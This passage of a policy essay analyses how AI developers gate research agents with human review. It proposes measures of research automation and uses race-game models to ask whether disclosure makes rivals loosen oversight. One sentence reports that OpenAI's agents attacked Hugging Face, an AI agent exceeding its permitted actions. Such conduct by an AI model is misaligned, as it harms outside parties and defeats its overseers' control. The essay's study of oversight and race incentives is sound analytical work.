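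None of these rules requires a developer to report how much its agents speed up research. An auditor hired under the accord could confirm that a company followed its own safety procedures without learning whether its research pace had doubled.

### Four measures that would tell more

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of AI research automation. Four of them would help most with the question of light gating:

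| Measure | What it might reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Less time on review suggests lighter gating | Time spent on code can rise or fall with the same gain in output |
| How a company divides its compute | A larger share for agents suggests they do more of the research | Agents may use more chips without producing more |
| Computing as a share of research spending | A rising share suggests that machines are replacing labour | Dearer chips or bigger training runs also raise it |
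| What agents may do without approval | A longer list suggests fewer human gates | A person who must approve an action may barely look at it |

The first measure would use software that automatically records how researchers divide their day. Chan and colleagues note that this would raise privacy concerns. Time use alone is also a poor guide to speed, because in Kwa's calculation researchers with nearly identical gains in output could spend very different shares of their time on code. The hours spent checking agents' work would be more useful.

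The share of spending that goes to computing is simple to calculate, but prices can distort it. A company that spends $4 billion on computing and $2 billion on researchers has a share of 67%. If chip rental prices rise by 30%, as Todd found they did over four months, the same chips cost $5.2 billion and the share rises to 72%, with no extra automation.

Permission lists are the most direct evidence of gating, but they describe a company's rules, not how people follow them. Users of Claude Code approve nearly all of its permission requests, so some of the approvals a list requires might involve little review.

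Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using the measures together. Suppose two developers each give a fifth of their research compute to agents. One requires approval for every large experiment, and its researchers spend 40% of their time on review. The other lets agents start experiments, and its researchers spend 10%. The compute figures would be the same, but the other two measures would show which developer had stopped requiring approval.

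These measures still describe how a company does research, not how fast its models improve. Another of the 14 measures, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, would help show that speed. It is close to the estimate of algorithmic progress that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

OpenAI has voluntarily published figures similar to several of the measures. Its November report covers how researchers allocate their time, what their agents' work costs relative to human labour, and the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September, OpenAI said the public needs to understand how the most capable systems inside the laboratories are developing and how they are driving research. It thinks publishing such figures should eventually be mandatory, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum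 speed*.

When companies publish figures voluntarily, they can choose what to reveal. The Rundown AI pointed out that OpenAI's dollar figures for agents are based on customer prices and don't show what the work costs the company. Outsiders therefore can't use them to work out how much of its compute goes to agents. OpenAI also has commercial reasons to publish impressive numbers, and its essay for businesses, *The work now within reach*, repeats the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. Chan and colleagues expect companies to share strong benchmark results willingly and perhaps leave out weak ones, and companies probably do the same with figures like this.

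### Telling the public without telling competitors

Any information that helps the public judge a company's speed is also available to its competitors. If Willison was right about the steep rise in OpenAI's chart of spending on agents, the chart showed roughly when staff began using the model that became GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet announced. A rival with its own usage data could probably learn more from the chart, such as how much a new model changes researchers' habits.

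Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals or averages. They think two promising candidates for this are how developers divide their compute and the share of research spending that goes to computing. Similarly, California's emergency services office will publish anonymised summaries of serious safety incidents each year from 2027.

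Averages would protect each company's figures less than they appear to, because there are so few leading developers. Suppose three of them report that agents use 10%, 20% and 30% of their research compute, and a government publishes the average, 20%. The first company knows its own figure, so it can work out that the other two add up to 50%. If the second has published its 20%, as OpenAI might, the first can work out that the third's figure is 30%.

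An average can also hide a company that is pulling ahead. The average speedup is twofold if three developers have each doubled their pace of model improvement, but it is the same if one has quadrupled its pace and the other two have not sped up. A government that received the separate figures could tell these cases apart, but rivals and the public, who would see only the average, could not. The government could publish the range too, without naming companies, but most people would guess which one was at the top.

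METR tried another arrangement for its first Frontier Risk Report. It gave each of the four companies whose internal models it had tested a detailed private report on itself. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public version, but they had no control over METR's conclusions, so the public got an independent judgement. This worked for a report on risks the four companies share. Ranking their research speeds would be harder, because the leading company might not want its rivals to know how far behind they were, and the company in last place might not want its investors to know its position.

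## How does not knowing change what rivals do?

A developer has to choose how much human review to keep without knowing how much its rivals have kept. Suppose that two developers, A and B, can each keep full review or loosen it, and that loosening speeds up research but makes a serious accident more likely. The values in this table are invented, and higher is better:

| | B keeps review | B loosens review |
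|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A loosens review | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Each developer does best if both keep review. A developer that loosens review alone gets ahead, but the extra risk of an accident lowers its payoff from 4 to 3. The worst outcome for either is to keep review while the other loosens it.

If A knew that B was keeping review, A would keep it too, because 4 is better than 3. If A knew that B had loosened, A would also loosen, because 2 is better than 0. If A doesn't know, and thinks there is a probability p that B has loosened, then:

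value of keeping review = 4 × (1 − p)

value of loosening = 3 × (1 − p) + 2 × p

A does better by keeping review only if p, the chance that B loosens, is below one third. At 40%, keeping review is worth 2.4 to A and loosening is worth 2.6, so A loosens. B has the same doubts about A and loosens too. Each gets 2 instead of 4, and their suspicions of each other, which may have been wrong at first, are now correct.

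The probability p stays high when information arrives slowly. In the earlier example, outsiders could not detect a doubled pace until the seventh month, so a rival that looks no faster today may already have a lead. The threshold also depends on how well a developer can recover after falling behind. If copying its rival raised a developer's worst outcome from 0 to 1, the developer would keep review until p reached one half.

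All this assumes that loosening alone is worth less than 4. If it were worth 5, each developer would do better by loosening no matter what the other did, and knowing the other's choice would not change its own. Economists call the first case a coordination game and the second a prisoner's dilemma.

The companies' leaders have described something like the coordination game. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and said "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said that an agreement to pause would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a study of technology races, opens with this exchange. But such statements are easy to make, and a pause is a bigger step than keeping human review.

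### Knowing how strong a rival is

The best-known model of an AI race suggests that better information can do harm. In *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster.

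A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing. Armstrong and colleagues worked out what the teams would do if they knew nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everybody's. For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| μ | e | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Teams know both |
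|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When teams know each other's capabilities, close races are the most dangerous. The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If the teams are level, neither takes any precautions. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risks, but a weak team can win only if its rival is weak too.

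The last row shows that openness is sometimes safer, when capability matters less and teams are less bothered by losing. Enmity matters more than secrecy in these examples. Making capabilities private lowers the risk by at most 9 percentage points, while halving enmity lowers it by 11 to 25 points when teams know at least their own capability. With five teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, the three probabilities are 60%, 67% and 67%, so secrecy hardly helps in this crowded race.

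Unlike these teams, AI companies know a good deal about their own capability, so the safest column doesn't apply to them. They also have no single finish line, and first place has changed hands several times in 2026. The information in the model is about how capable a rival is, whereas the developer in the first table worries about whether its rival has loosened review.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the team with the best score always wins. In their version, which is about two states, the chance of winning depends on each side's performance, k (capability minus safety), and on a number m that they call decisiveness:

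chance that A wins = e^(m × k_A) / (e^(m × k_A) + e^(m × k_B))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, not enmity. If A's performance is 0.1 higher than B's, A wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50. When m is low, cutting safety raises a side's chance of winning only slightly, so both sides are more careful.

When two rivals learn each other's capabilities, they may compete less if they are far apart, or cut safety to win if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the push to cut safety is stronger only when the race is highly decisive. In the case they plotted, sharing information made the race more dangerous when m, the measure of decisiveness, was above about 6, and safer when it was below.

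AI companies hold leads of a few weeks, which rivals soon close. This suggests that the race between them is not very decisive today, in which case openness should make it safer. But if AI research sped itself up so much that a small lead kept growing, the race would be highly decisive (a high m), and telling two close rivals how close they were could be dangerous. People who disagree about publishing capability figures may therefore really disagree about how long a lead would last.

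Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's carelessness can cause harm. This fits companies running agents, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face when no one had won a race. When neither side knows any capabilities, enmity is 0.9 and both sides affect safety equally, their formula gives about 55% as much safety effort as when only the winner's effort matters. Each side takes the full loss of speed from its own caution, but that caution removes only part of the risk.

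### Not seeing a rival stop

In Fudenberg and Koh's newer model, neither firm knows what its rival is doing. Two firms keep improving a technology, and each improvement raises the firm's profits and the risk of a disaster that ends the industry. Either firm can stop for good at any time. The risk comes from developing the technology, not from selling it, so the model suits agents that companies use internally.

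If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop, as long as the risk grows large enough compared with the extra profit. A firm that stops at that point knows its rival will see this and stop too. But if the rival takes time to find out, the firm that stopped loses business to a rival that is still improving, while the risk of disaster continues. If the delay is long enough, it can be rational for both firms to keep racing until disaster strikes.

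Trust also matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm can suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. If both firms have little trust, they always race to disaster. At middling levels of trust, they may stop immediately or race forever. Up to a point, faster detection can then make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for the other to stop first. Once detection is fast enough, stopping early becomes sensible again.

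The pauses of 2026 were limited. OpenAI restarted its training within weeks, and Anthropic's delay leaves its other research running. A developer risks less by pausing for six weeks than by stopping permanently, but a short pause also gives rivals less reason to think the developer will hold back later.

People in a race also may not weigh risks as carefully as firms in a model do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development under three levels of risk. Their choices depended more on their position in the race than on the level of risk or their own attitude to risk. If company leaders behave the same way, a mistaken belief that they are behind could lead them to loosen review even when they know it is dangerous. But the participants had no safety staff, lawyers or regulators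 to restrain them.

Not knowing whether superintelligence is possible may make rivals less likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries deciding whether to race to superintelligence. In its model, a joint pause becomes more attractive when the winner's advantage is smaller, or when neither side is sure that superintelligence is possible. That doubt is about the technology, not the rival, and it will probably shrink as agents get better at research.

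### A limit that rivals can check

On 30 November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would need to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI argued that careful labs would be left behind without shared rules, and said that its own September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

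They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower is better. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one in two lowers the perplexity to 2. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity. Pachocki had published OpenAI's scores the week before. He acknowledged that the scores gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

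Perplexity has an advantage over counting chips because it also reflects better methods, which seem to account for much of the recent acceleration. But it only partly measures what a model can do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own scores. He called loss an excellent research tool but thought it had drawbacks as a limit, and he stressed that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a gap of well over a year of progress at Anthropic's old pace. Anthropic warns that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems,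 and that they could use the delay to find better training methods.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much a cap on perplexity might slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as among the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. A cap might therefore halve the pace of progress at most. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading closed models, whose developers would put more effort into other methods under a cap.

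The limit would also give companies a reason to make their models look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one unless they read the training code and data, and perhaps trained the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that companies also divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make a shared test set. They support the proposal if a third party judges compliance, but OpenAI has not said who would check or what would happen to a company that broke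 the rules.

The first table shows why checking matters. Suppose A thinks there is a 40% chance that B has secretly broken an agreement, and an inspection finds nothing. If the inspection would catch 70% of breaches and never raises a false alarm, A's suspicion falls to 0.12 / 0.72, or 17%. That is below one third, so A keeps its side of the agreement. If the inspection would catch only 20% of breaches, A's suspicion falls only to 35%, and A still does better by breaking the agreement. An inspection can therefore be useful without being perfect, but it has to catch enough breaches that a clean result persuades the rival to keep the agreement.

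Even an accurate perplexity score would not show whether people still review agents' work. A limit might reduce the reward for loosening review, since a faster developer would reach it sooner and then have to wait. But Larsen and colleagues warn that companies could keep finding better training methods without using them. A developer with looser review would probably find more of these methods, and could pull ahead quickly if the limit were lifted or somebody broke it. Rivals would then worry about hidden training methods instead of a hidden model.

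### Secrecy, openness and commercial rivalry

In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds as early as 1959. By 1961 the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this "missile gap" to show how a hidden capability can frighten a rival into a dangerous race. But the United States built most of its missiles after it learned the truth, and had more than 1,000 by 1965. Better information either came too late to stop the race or could not have stopped it at all.

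Sputnik better supports the opposite view, that learning of a rival's progress can intensify a race. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States launched its first satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to build their own. Armstrong and colleagues, whose model gives the strongest argument for secrecy, concede that secrecy can also make it harder for rivals to build the trust needed for an agreement.

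METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled could have alarmed rivals into speeding up, as Sputnik did. In the month that followed, however, OpenAI published its perplexity scores and proposed limits, and Anthropic published its own scores in return. This suggests that openness can encourage more openness, at least when companies lose little by disclosing. But either company may also have responded to METR's report by speeding up in private.

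A more pessimistic view is that companies would loosen review regardless of what they knew, because faster research earns money. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm continues whatever its rival does while the risk is low compared with the profit. Rivalry then keeps it going longer, even if each firm can see immediately when the other stops. In one numerical example, firms whose profits don't depend on who is ahead stop after 1.0 units of time, when the disaster rate is 0.3 per unit. If profits depend on who is ahead, firms may continue until about 3.5 units, when the rate is 0.8.

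Companies clearly had reason to loosen some checks on their agents even without fear of rivals. People who approved commands one at a time caught few mistakes, so replacing them with an automatic check was attractive. Fear that a rival is secretly ahead is more likely to affect reviews that catch serious mistakes but take days, such as a review before a large training run.

An assessor could help with these without revealing how capable either company's models are. METR has staff with access at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and with both companies' consent it could tell each whether people at the other still approve every frontier training run. In the first table, a reliable yes would bring p close to zero, and both companies would keep their reviews. But if being the only one to loosen were worth 5, each would have a reason to drop its review as soon as it heard that the other had kept its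 own.
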